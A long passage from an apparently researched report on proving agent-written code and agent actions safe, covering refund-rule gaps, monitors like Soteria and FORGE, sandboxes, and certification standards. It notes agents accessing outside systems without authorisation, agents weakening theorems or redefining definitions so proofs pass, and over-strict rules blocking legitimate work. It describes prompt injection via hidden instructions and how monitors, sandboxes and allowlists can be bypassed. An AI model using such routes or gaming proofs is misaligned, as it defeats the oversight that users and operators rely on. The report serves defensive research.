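The solver now looks for values where the smaller of the amount claimed and the price paid is larger than the price paid. There are none, so the plan passes. If the customer claims $95 on an order of $80, she gets $80.

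Now suppose the message also asks the shop to send the money to a different card, and the refund tool allows this:

```
refund(4417, min(claimed, order.paid), card = "ending 2208")
```

The obligations are the same as before, so this plan passes too, and someone who has broken into the customer's account can collect her refund. The rules limit how much the shop pays and how often, but not where the money goes. Once someone notices this gap, it is easy to close with a rule that refunds must go to the card used for the purchase. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gives the same requirement as an example of a rule that an agent's work should satisfy. The rules also allow negative amounts, so a claim of −$50 passes, and a badly designed payment system might charge the customer $50.

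In Meijer's example of a missing case, a user asks an agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the specification requires only that both be gone afterwards. The agent deletes every text file in the folder (`*.txt`). The proof still succeeds, but it fails once the specification also requires all other files to remain.

The airline rule in *Soteria* may have a similar gap. As published, it allows a cancellation if the agent has already looked up the reservation and found it to be in business class. In the run described above, the agent did its look-ups before the upgrade, so the rule would have blocked the cancellation. But an agent that looked up the reservation again after the upgrade would apparently satisfy the rule, provided it also checked that the customer had not yet flown.

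### How well this works in tests

Soteria is a working system much like the one Meijer proposes. The agent writes a plan without loops, Dafny checks it against the rules, and the agent gets up to eight attempts to repair it. Planning is fast enough for a conversation. The median time per turn was 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and 99% of turns took less than 8 seconds. Meijer and colleagues tested it on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service, and work with files and documents. They wrote 98 rules, spending a few hours on each of the three areas.

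With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best alternative. In retail, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%. The plan seems to have helped the agent finish. Without one, Opus often gathered everything it needed for an exchange and then passed the customer to a human. On file tasks, Opus completed 19% with Soteria and 30% with no safeguards, though without safeguards it broke rules in more than half of them.

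Soteria broke no rules in any of the tests, but the tests counted violations of the same rules that its *run-time monitor* enforces. The monitor checks each tool call just before it happens and blocks any that would break a rule, which makes the result less impressive. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some rules and added others, so a violation that no rule covers could still have gone uncounted.

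They also measured how much each part of the system contributed on the 50 airline tasks:

| Set-up | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 13 | 27 | 44%, 32% |
| Plan with proof | 10 | 24 | 46%, 32% |
| Plan with proof, built from ready-made parts | 12 | 22 | 50%, 38% |
| The same, with the run-time monitor | 0 | 0 | 60%, 62% |

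The proof alone prevented very few violations, probably mainly because the agent does not have to follow the plan and may call other tools, so what ran was not always what Dafny had checked. This is a clear failure of the fourth premise. Soteria has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan, as Meijer's design does, but it also blocks harmless steps outside the plan. For example, an agent cancelling one reservation could not look up another that the customer had asked about in the same message.

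Having a second model judge each call is much easier to set up, but it helped little in these tests. When Opus judged its own proposed calls in the airline tasks, 11 violations occurred, the same number as with no safeguard.

### Proving the gate instead of the script

It may make more sense to prove something about the *gate*, the program that every tool call has to pass through, than about each script, because a script may exist for ten seconds while the shop's rules stay in force for months.

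Suppose the shop's gate counts the refunds for each order. It allows a refund only if the order's count is 0, and then sets the count to 1. We can prove that no count ever exceeds 1 with the same reasoning used for a loop invariant. Every count starts at 0. An allowed refund raises one count from 0 to 1, and no other action changes any count. The claim therefore holds after any number of actions in any sequence, whatever scripts the agents write, so the same short proof covers every future task.

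*Tether* (2026) applies this method to a realistic set of 24 rules, some of which keep secret data out of an agent's context. A language model writes a proof that the rules' guarantee holds for runs of any length, and Lean checks the proof. Bhat and colleagues use a model to translate a written policy into a Lean specification, write a checker for each rule, and prove that the checker accepts and rejects exactly what the specification requires. With checkers generated from the policy, a small model, Qwen3-30B, completed 87% of a set of telecom service tasks, up from 32%.

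Checks that need less computation can also find faults in the rules. *NOMOS* (2026) compares each generated rule with the list of arguments its tool accepts, which takes milliseconds and needs no solver. It found nine rules that depended on an argument the tool did not have and would have blocked the tool permanently. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to search for short sequences of tool calls on which the rules and a model of the tools disagree. A disagreement can mean a rule is too weak, too strict, or based on a wrong idea of what a tool does.

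AWS sells a gate of this kind. Customers write its rules in the language of Cedar, AWS's verified access checker, and the gate refuses anything that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds are limited to "$500 or less". The formal rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which is an error on the safe side.

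The bigger problem is that the gate receives too little information. In AWS's worked example, it receives the user's identity, the order number (12345) and the refund amount ($450), but not the price paid or any record of earlier refunds. A Cedar rule depends only on the request it is evaluating, so two $450 refunds on order 12345 would both pass. The shop could not express either of its two rules with this information and would have to enforce them elsewhere, most naturally inside the refund tool.

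### What the proofs assume about the outside world

A proof about a plan assumes that the tools obey their contracts, which nobody has proved. A payment company's service has no formal model that the shop could check, and the company can change the service overnight. Soteria compares each result with the contract and stops if they disagree, but by then the money may already have been sent. If a call fails, for instance because the network times out, Soteria lets the agent try again. If the payment service had sent the $80 but its reply was lost, a second attempt would pay the customer again, even though the plan contains a single refund and the proof is valid.

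Data can also change between the check and the action. Suppose two agents handle order 4417 at the same time because the customer wrote twice. Both look up the order, find no refund, and issue one. The solver proved each plan correct on the assumption that nobody else would touch the order between the lookup and the payment. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents a benchmark of 66 tasks for studying this problem in AI agents. Three countermeasures combined reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change after the agent has planned what to click.

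An old and reliable way to prevent duplicate refunds is to have the database check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single step that nothing can interrupt. This works only where the shop controls the database, so an agent that books a hotel on someone else's website can't use it.

The formal rules may also misstate the written policy, as can any specification that a model writes from plain language. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that existing systems typically do not validate the translation.

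### Sandboxes, narrow permissions and monitors

Much of what a coding agent does will not fit into a small planning language. Meijer would like to abandon Python, partly because importing a library can change what addition does. But agents routinely write Python and shell scripts and are unlikely to stop soon, so other safeguards have to cover that code.

A *sandbox* can prevent the deletion of `/shared/survey-2019`. If the script can write only to the user's own project folder, it cannot alter or delete that directory, whatever language it is in and whatever the agent intended, and nobody has to analyse the script. However, a sandbox's restrictions are very coarse. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blocking all external email, which stops some attacks but also a lot of legitimate work. Inside the project folder,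 the sandbox also cannot distinguish a file the user wanted to delete from one she wanted to keep.

*Narrow permissions* limit what the agent's accounts can do, for example by giving it read-only access to a database. Someone has to choose the limits for each kind of task. Meijer points out that if the agent instead asks for permission at every step, users tire of it and click "Allow" without reading.

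A monitor can make finer distinctions because it has access to the actual values and earlier events. Palumbo and colleagues built one called FORGE, which records which messages and files may have influenced each action. If an agent reads a supplier's document containing hidden instructions, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company, FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both an untrusted source and a secret. It would allow the same email if it depended only on public documents. In five trials of such an attack, an agent told only not to leak data sent the secret every time, and with FORGE it never did. For a coding agent in VS Code, FORGE blocked the upload of new code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

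Each decision took well under a millisecond in tests on airline service. The main drawback is that the rules also block legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, FORGE cut the success rate of attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. But when nobody was attacking, the agent, which used the older model GPT-4o, completed only 62.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 83.7%. With a stricter set of rules it completed only 33.2%. These figures suggest that refusals can seriously hinder an agent, at least where the rules forbid most of the plans that would do the job. Meijer, by contrast, argues that a refusal hardly matters because the agent can simply write another plan.

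FORGE did better on the airline tasks, where agents' completion rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. The airline's rules were part of those tasks, so blocking a forbidden step often led the agent back to the right answer.

A monitor that checks one call at a time cannot take later calls into account. Suppose a plan cancels a customer's order and then requests a refund that the rules forbid. The monitor allows the cancellation and blocks the refund, which leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money. A checker that examines the whole plan rejects it before the first step runs. A monitor also cannot enforce a liveness property, such as the rule in the file tasks that the agent must read each file back after writing it.

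It is therefore worth combining a proof, which can reject plans that would end badly, with a monitor, which can catch departures from the plan. A sandbox is still necessary underneath, because a monitor checks only what passes through it. Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantees for code that opens its own network connection, which a shell command can easily do.

The combination costs more in customer service because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards. On file tasks, which need only one plan, the cost fell from 97 cents to 43 cents because the agent wasted fewer steps.

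This leaves little to review later, since the script is gone. Avni and colleagues propose recording the request, the answer, the proof and the checker's version in a log that nobody can alter, before anyone acts on the answer. The log would show which rules were in force when the shop paid a bad refund, but it would not prevent the refund.

### Agents that reach outside systems

In 2026, AI laboratories found that some of their agents had accessed outside systems without authorisation. Proving the agents' code correct would not have prevented this, and would only have made the break-ins more reliable, because a program written to break into a server is correct if it gets in.

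Checking permissions might have helped, and the rule could have been a simple list of addresses that the agent may contact. But a firewall can enforce such a list by refusing every other connection, without a proof about the agent's code. The main risk is that an agent could find gaps in the firewall or the sandbox, as agents have in proof checkers.

The code worth verifying here is therefore the code that confines the agent, together with its settings. It is small compared with everything agents write, it changes slowly, and its specification does not depend on what the agent is trying to do. The proof would still assume that the list of permitted addresses is right. If one of them belongs to a server that forwards requests, an agent can use it to reach the rest of the internet without breaking the rule.

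## What existing standards and laws ask of software, whoever wrote it

A company can mostly decide for itself whether to prove anything about its software, including the software that confines its agents. But in some industries a regulator or customer demands evidence before anyone may use a program, and a new European law extends such demands to ordinary products. For each set of rules, the important questions are what evidence it requires, who checks it, whether a formal proof counts, and whether it matters that a machine wrote the code.

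No standard or law in force or in public draft appears to require a proof because an AI agent wrote the code. Several would accept one, and the rules for aircraft software come closest to specifying the requirements an AI code generator would have to meet.

### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the United States, Europe and Canada use a standard called DO-178C, issued in 2011 by two industry bodies, RTCA and EUROCAE, to approve the software in commercial aircraft. The standard is not a law, and the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), guidance from the US aviation regulator, calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of meeting the airworthiness rules. A company that chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA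 DO-178*, the equivalent guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency, recognises the same documents.

Each piece of software gets an assurance level based on the harm an error in it could do. The levels run from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft. The developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. Most objectives are checks, for example that the code complies with its requirements and that the tests cover those requirements. The developer submits its plans and a summary of the results to the FAA and has to show the rest of its evidence on request.

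Under DO-178C, every requirement must trace to the code and tests that address it, and all code must trace back to a requirement. An FAA comparison of DO-178C with its predecessor says that the standard calls code that traces to no requirement "extraneous code", and tells FAA engineers to make sure developers have classified such code properly. Tracing would catch the options and helper functions that coding agents commonly add without being asked, which are a problem in an aircraft even if they work perfectly.

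A supplement called DO-333 sets out when formal proof counts, and it requires the analysis to be sound. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, formal methods can be used for almost every verification objective, and a proof may replace most categories of test, but not the tests that show the software works on the computer it will run on. If `reduce` were used on an aircraft, its seven-line theorem could replace the unit tests that check whether it returns the right remainder, but the developer would still have to run the program on the flight hardware.

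The tests that a proof replaces run the compiled program, but most proofs are about source code, so the developer also has to show that the compiler preserved the proved properties. AdaCore suggests running the integration tests twice, once with the program checking its own preconditions and postconditions as it runs and once without, and confirming that the results agree. This is reasonable, but because it is still testing, it could miss a compiler fault that appears only on an untried input. A proof about the binary, like DeepMind's for Signal, would meet the requirement more directly.

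Few companies have used the supplement. NASA paid Boeing and Rockwell Collins to write three worked examples, which NASA's *DO 333 case studies* describes as an aid to both applicants and certification authorities. Even AdaCore, which sells a proof tool, calls experience with replacing tests with proofs "somewhat limited".

### Either qualify the tool or verify its output

DO-178C's rule about tools applies to language models, although the standard doesn't mention them. A company has to *qualify* a tool if it automates, removes or reduces a step in the process and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means collecting evidence about the tool itself to make up for the missing evidence about each of its outputs. A companion document, DO-330, describes how to do this. The qualification holds only for one project, so vendors can at most sell a tool as "qualifiable".

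How much evidence the tool needs depends on what an error in it could do and on the level of the aircraft software. TQL-1 is the most demanding tool qualification level, and TQL-5 the least. The FAA's guidance gives these levels:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
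| Miss a fault, when the team also uses the tool's results to drop some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a team has an agent write level A code that controls a fuel pump.

- If nobody verifies the code, the agent could put a fault into the aircraft, so the team would have to qualify the agent at TQL-1.
- If the team verifies the code as thoroughly as the standard requires for a human author, it does not have to qualify the agent at all.
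- If the team relies on GNATprove for part of that verification, it has to qualify GNATprove, normally at TQL-5. If it also cites the proofs as a reason to leave out run-time checks for overflow, GNATprove needs TQL-4.
- If the agent writes the tests as well and nobody reviews them, the agent has become a verification tool with unverified output, and the team has to qualify it after all.

Qualifying a language model at TQL-1 looks hopeless for now. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker of that name, DO-330 requires even a verification tool to have a document stating its intended behaviour and limits, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling anomalies, and strict control over which version people use. At the highest levels, the developer must also build the tool much like aircraft software, with requirements that trace to the tool's own code, but nobody derives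 a language model's weights from requirements. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, adds that AI results are probabilistic and fit badly with a process designed for predictable tools. ELISA concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until someone updates the qualification standard.

Even code generators that are far more predictable than a language model get little trust. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a conventional program that turns engineers' diagrams into C code for nuclear plants. Its output is long but straight-line code, and most of it calls standard blocks that the developers have already qualified. The translation still needs careful verification to rule out an error in the generator. An agent can write any C program, so reviewers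 have to read more of its code with less to rely on.

That leaves verifying the output. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) argues that accepting a model's code with minimal review "offers no path to certification" under the standards for aircraft, industrial equipment and cars, partly because models give no formal guarantee of correctness. The conclusion is right about unreviewed code, but the reason proves too much. Human programmers give no such guarantee either, and DO-178C does not qualify programmers. It has other people verify what they write. Agent-written code can take the same route, at much the same cost, since most of the expense of level A software lies in the verification, which the agent's speed at writing does nothing to reduce. (The same paper has a model's Java code go through an automated chain of formal checks, and claims only that the resulting evidence is a step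 toward certification.)

European regulators have begun to apply the rule to AI explicitly. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". An organisation that relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The rule plainly fits coding agents, though the paper does not mention them.

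The word "independently" could cause a lot of argument. DO-178C already requires someone other than the developer to do the checking for many objectives at the higher levels. In the Bun port, copies of Claude reviewed other copies' work. The copies are separate in that neither has seen the other's reasoning, but they can share a misreading, as the last sections showed for specifications and tests. EASA's paper doesn't settle whether such a review would count as independent, and a regulator seems unlikely to accept it for level A.

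The rule also applies to provers. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that a company generally has to qualify a tool that produces formal evidence, and that such tools had rarely been qualified. Because a proof assistant's kernel checks the agent's proofs, the rule should require a company to qualify only the kernel and the other programs in the trusted base, not the agent.

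But qualification ties a company to one version of a tool, and *ESBMC* warns that any release that changes the tool's capabilities may need qualifying again. Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. A company that had qualified the June version would have had to choose between keeping a checker with publicly known bugs and qualifying a new version. Keeping the old version would have been much riskier for checking an agent's proofs than a person's.

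Other documents may soon deal with AI tools directly. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324, an aviation standard on AI planned for the end of 2026. But most of the new aviation guidance concerns AI used in aircraft or control towers. When EASA (2026) released its latest concept paper on AI in June, it announced that the paper covers reinforcement learning and advanced automation. The announcement did not mention AI that writes conventional software.

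### Machinery, cars and security certificates

IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in industry, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to cars. Each grades software into four levels by risk and lists methods, with how strongly it recommends each one at each level. IEC 61508 recommends formal proof at its second and third levels and highly recommends it at the fourth. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at its two highest levels. Neither standard makes proof compulsory, because a developer who can justify the choice may use other methods. The assessor must be more independent of the developer as the risk rises, and at the highest level must come from a separate organisation.

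ISO 26262 requires the developer to judge whether a fault in a tool could introduce an error into the product or let one go undetected, and how likely a later step is to prevent or catch that error. An agent that writes braking code clearly could introduce an error. The developer need not qualify the agent if later steps are very likely to catch its mistakes, but must do so if the only later step is a thin test suite. This rule is more flexible than the aviation one but easier to abuse, because somebody under pressure to ship has to estimate how good the later checks are.

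The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. A licensed laboratory examines the product and a national body issues the certificate. Of all the requirements in these texts, the highest of the standard's seven assurance levels comes closest to making proof compulsory. At level 7, the developer has to write a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and prove that they correspond. The proof doesn't have to extend to the source code, which evaluators connect to the design by less formal means and by testing. seL4's proof covers the C code, so it goes beyond what level 7 requires. The evaluators also examine the development tools, but they apply the same requirements whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

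FIPS 140, the best-known certification scheme for cryptography, is narrower. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use modules validated against it, so it matters for libraries like SymCrypt. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian partner issue the certificate. For each algorithm, the laboratory runs inputs supplied by NIST's system and checks the outputs against the correct answers. At the highest of the four levels, the developer must also document preconditions and postconditions for the module's components, but does not have to prove that the code meets them. Cryptography is the area of software with the most proofs, but a library with a complete proof goes through the same tests as one without and gets no formal credit for it.

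### Rules for ordinary software

Most agent-written code isn't used in aircraft or sent to a validation laboratory. The closest thing to a general American standard for it is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, SP 800-218, a list of voluntary practices for developers. Developers who follow it review the code, analyse it with tools, or do both, as they choose. Proof would count as analysis, but the framework doesn't call for it.

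In 2024 NIST added SP 800-218A, a profile for developers of generative AI models. One sentence of its scope addresses AI-generated source code. It makes no distinction between such code and human-written code, on the assumption that developers should evaluate all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. This principle is reasonable, but it depends on someone having the capacity to evaluate all the code, which was no longer the case at the company that He and colleagues studied.

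The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers nearly all products with digital elements sold in the EU, from routers to phone apps, with exceptions for sectors that have their own rules. Under the adopted text, it entered into force on 10 December 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

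By then a manufacturer will have to assess the risks of its product, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test and review it regularly, provide security updates, and keep technical documentation that shows all this. For most products the manufacturer checks its own compliance, but some more sensitive categories, such as firewalls, need an outside body to check it. The Act neither requires nor forbids formal proof, and a manufacturer could include one in its documentation. The manufacturer is responsible for the product whoever wrote the code, so it can't excuse a vulnerability by saying that an agent introduced it. This responsibility gives companies a reason to care about agent-written code, which the voluntary frameworks do not. But the Act's rule against shipping exploitable vulnerabilities covers only known ones. A proof is most useful against vulnerabilities that nobody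 knows about, and the Act doesn't require a manufacturer to show that there are none.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has written an AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels of strictness for applications that use AI. Anyone may apply it and choose who checks the result. It is the only general-purpose document here that treats machine authorship as a reason for extra care. Drafts included an appendix on AI-assisted coding that called for a qualified engineer to review generated code, scanners to run on it before merging, and fuzzing or property-based tests for security-critical behaviour. These are sensible checks of the kinds described in the first section, but none of them proves that the code is safe.

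### NIST's work on agents

In January 2026, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, asked the public about the security of AI agents. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* summarises the topics as threats to agents, good practice, ways to assess an agent's security, and whether one can monitor or constrain an agent's environment. On 17 February, NIST published *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three parts: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols for agents, and researching agent identity and security. NIST itself will produce "voluntary guidelines". The initiative's page does not mention verifying the code that agents write.

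The most developed part concerns identity. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked how an organisation might identify its agents and how they differ from other software. It received more than 600 responses and on 27 October published ten principles based on them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should stay separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should leave a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every principle, and plans a practice guide.

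These principles would help with the deleted survey directory and the refund sent to a stranger's card, because both were permission failures. They describe a check that every action goes through, but they don't require proof that the check works, and they don't address the code itself.

NIST is also writing *control overlays*. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems, and an overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The project received its name on 20 October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By early December NIST had posted an outline for only one of the five, on predictive AI, so there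 was no draft for agents yet.

NIST's catalogue already contains an optional control that requires a developer to write a formal specification and prove, as far as feasible, that the specification is consistent with a formal security policy. None of NIST's standard baselines includes this control. An overlay for agents could select it, which would be the most direct way to require proof using existing federal text. However, like the top level of the Common Criteria, the control requires proof only about specifications, not about the code itself.

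ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of frontier models, such as confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

### What the AI laboratories promise

Companies that make coding agents mostly leave the checking to the user. When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it told users to review and validate all agent-generated code by hand before integrating and executing it. Users cannot follow this advice exactly, because Codex runs its own drafts as it works. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also makes the user responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them.

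The laboratories have described how they write code for themselves more than they have committed to any practice. Sumner's account of the Bun port is unusually detailed, but it describes one project and doesn't bind Anthropic to do the next one the same way. The laboratories' frontier safety frameworks do contain commitments, mainly to test models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards when the tests find them. Those commitments concern what a model could do on its own or if people misused it, and a model can pass every such test and still write an SSH program that derives the wrong keys.

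No major laboratory appears to have publicly promised to prove any class of its agent-written code, or to publish how much of that code a person has read. This is a little odd, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shown that they can prove other people's code.

### The answers side by side

| Instrument | Evidence it wants | Who checks | Does proof count? | Does it matter that a machine wrote the code? |
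|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, DO-333, DO-330 | Requirements, code and tests that trace to each other | The developer, then the aviation authority | Yes, in place of most tests | Only if nobody verifies the output |
| IEC 61508, ISO 26262 | Recommended methods by risk level | An assessor, more independent at higher risk | Recommended at higher levels | Only if later checks might miss its errors |
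| Common Criteria | Design documents, code, tests | A licensed laboratory and a national body | Compulsory at level 7, for the design | No |
| FIPS 140 | Documents and test results | An accredited laboratory, NIST and its Canadian partner | No formal credit | No |
| SP 800-218 and 218A | Good development practice | The developer | Permitted, not mentioned | No, explicitly |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Risk assessment and technical documentation | Usually the manufacturer | Permitted, not required | No |
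| OWASP's AI standard | A checklist of controls | Whoever applies it | Not required | Yes, in drafts: extra review and testing |
| NIST's agent work | Identity, permissions, records | Nobody yet | Not mentioned | It concerns what agents do, not the code they write |
| Laboratories' statements | Review by the user | The user | Not promised | Yes, as a warning |

The rules in the upper rows, which give some credit for proof or say how to handle an untrusted tool, apply to little software. Both Bun and the shop's refund program fall under the lower rows, as does most other software that agents write. There the developer usually judges its own evidence, and a proof counts for no more than a well-organized set of test results.

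Even DO-333, the text most favourable to proof, dates from 2011 and was written for teams of engineers who want their proof to be right. It requires a sound method and an explanation of the mathematics behind it. An agent can use a sound method and still exclude difficult code from the proof or weaken a theorem until it passes. A careful auditor might catch this under the general rules on requirements and reviews, but the standard gives her no particular reason to look for it.

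Nearly all these rules also take effect only when a product is about to fly, go on sale or enter service, long after the agent has run its draft code. NIST's principles and OWASP's checklist apply earlier, by limiting what the agent can access, but they require no evidence about the code it runs within those limits.

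## What a standard for agent-written code would have to require

No standards body has published requirements for proving agent-written code safe. The eight requirements below are derived from the argument's four premises and describe what a buyer would need to see before relying on each one.

1. A risk tier, which fixes the minimum that the developer has to prove.
2. Approval of the specification by someone other than the agent that writes the code.
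3. A coverage list, showing what the developer has proved, what has only passed tests, and what has had neither.
4. A trust list of every axiom, exclusion and trusted component.
5. A second check of the proofs by an independent and current checker.
6. A link from the proof to the exact binary in use.
7. Repeat checks after every change.
8. A record that an outside auditor can rerun.

The tier, the approval and the coverage list address whether the formal property is the one people want. The trust list and the second check address the checker, while the link and the repeat checks address what actually runs. The record lets outsiders confirm the rest. No requirement can make a proof affordable, so only the tiers reflect the premise about cost, by sparing developers from paying for proofs that are not worth it.

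*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) is the closest published proposal. In it, a person approves a "Verification Contract" before any code exists, a verifier separate from the building agent collects the evidence, and a report marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified. Most of the evidence comes from tests, with proof as an option for critical guarantees, so the proposal has little on axioms, proof checkers or binaries. Others have worked out some of those parts.

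### Getting the property right

A standard that demanded a full proof of everything would apply to almost nothing, because hardly anyone could afford it. The aircraft rules avoid this by grading software according to the harm a fault could do. Three grades would probably be enough here:

| Tier | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A script that renames one user's photos | A memory-safe language and tests |
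| Middle | An online shop's refund program | Proofs of a few stated rules and of no run-time errors in the code that enforces them; fuzzing of unproved code that reads outside input |
| High | An encryption library, or the firewall around an agent | The same, plus a proof of functional correctness and tests against an independent program |

The evidence would be a short assessment, written and signed by the developer, of the worst thing a fault could do. Sion and April also want stronger evidence for riskier code, so a rule about who may read a document would need much stronger tests than a formatting tool. A developer could technically meet this requirement but defeat its purpose by splitting a dangerous program into pieces that each look harmless. The faulty SSH key derivation, for instance, was one small step that put four values in order and hashed them. Each piece should therefore have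 the same tier as the most critical program that depends on it.

The specification needs outside approval because an agent that has misread a standard will probably misread it again when it writes the specification. The evidence is a dated copy of the specification with the approver's name and any questions they raised. The copy has to be older than the code because, as *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out, a specification written after the code only describes it.

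Approval is easy to fake, since a manager can click "approve" on 26,000 lines without reading them. Even honest approval doesn't guarantee that the formal version captures what people wanted. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Puxue Tan, 2026) treats approval as a recorded act, not as proof that it does.

The approver also has to see every definition that the specification uses. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's build, replay tool and axiom audit all accept this. Nobody would approve 1 + 0 = 0, but redefining the remainder sign in the same way could make a sensible-looking theorem about `reduce` worthless. The definitions therefore belong in a file that the agent cannot change.

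A second AI model can help with the review, though the evidence is thin. In Sion and April's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and tests for them. Those tests caught 85.1% of 46 planted faults. A fresh copy of the same model, which wrote tests from the specification before it saw the code, caught 95.4%. It also flagged points that the specification left open, such as whether the label that identifies a payment request may be empty. GPT-5.5 in the same role also caught 85.1%. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so that result may reflect GPT-5.5 in particular and not the use of another company's model. The code that Sonnet wrote for the services was also correct every time, so the experiment didn't measure how well a second model catches mistakes that agents actually make.

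Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models, whose errors were substantially correlated even between models from different companies. So it seems sensible to let models draft and criticise specifications but leave approval to a person who knows what the program is for.

The coverage list puts every part of the program under "proved", "tested" or "neither". Philipp uses slightly different labels, calling a property "proven" if GNATprove has proved it, "validated" if it has passed an automatic check short of proof, such as official test vectors, and "tested" if the program has worked with someone else's program. Each entry in the coverage list has to name the property, because "proved" alone could mean anything from "does not crash" to "computes the right answer". Without that, a developer could comply by quoting a total such as 49,280 proved obligations, which is accurate but tells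 the reader nothing about SSH keys.

Missing evidence should count as "neither", however good the results look. Tan applied a similar rule to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI-written computer model of the part passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses looked favourable. But there was too little evidence that the stress calculation had settled on a stable answer, so the result was left to an engineer's judgement instead of passing automatically.

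### Trusting the checker

A tool should build the trust list by extracting every axiom, every `pragma Assume`, all code marked as outside the proof, and the version of every compiler, translator and runtime. A person then writes a reason next to each entry. The agent should not compile the list, because it may have a reason to omit something.

The list must also include assumptions inherited from dependencies. Of the 100 benchmark tasks Lwin ran, 12 could inherit forbidden axioms from the surrounding project, six of them through a lemma whose own proof was unfinished. Lwin's audit found no axioms that agents had added. A developer could still meet the requirement in form only, by writing an entry as vague as "the operating system works correctly" or a list so long that nobody reads it.

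The evidence for the second check is the output of two checkers that share no code, run on a machine the agent cannot reach. It also includes the checkers' versions and the date of the run. A developer who wanted to cheat could choose as the second checker a direct port of the first, which may have the same faults, or an old version of an independent checker.

The standard should define "current" as the newest release on the day of the check, and require a new check whenever someone publishes a soundness fix. An annual check would have been almost useless in the summer of 2026. After the kernel fixes of July and August, Lean released fixes on 14 September for three more soundness issues that people had found by using AI to attack the kernel.

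### Matching the proof to what runs

A *digest* is a short code computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. The developer can record the digests of the proved source, the compiled binary and the file on the server. Building the proved source on two separate machines should produce the same binary, which confirms that the binary came from that source.

The wrong proof can be stored even when nobody is cheating. In 5 of 97 cases, Lwin found that the proof on disk was not the one the agent had submitted, because runs had reused the same folders. The system now accepts a proof only if the submission, compilation and review all have the same digest.

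A developer could meet the letter of this requirement but not its purpose by printing a binary's digest next to a proof about source code, without showing that the binary was built from that source. Even if the developer shows this, an unverified compiler stays on the list of trusted components unless the proof is about the binary itself.

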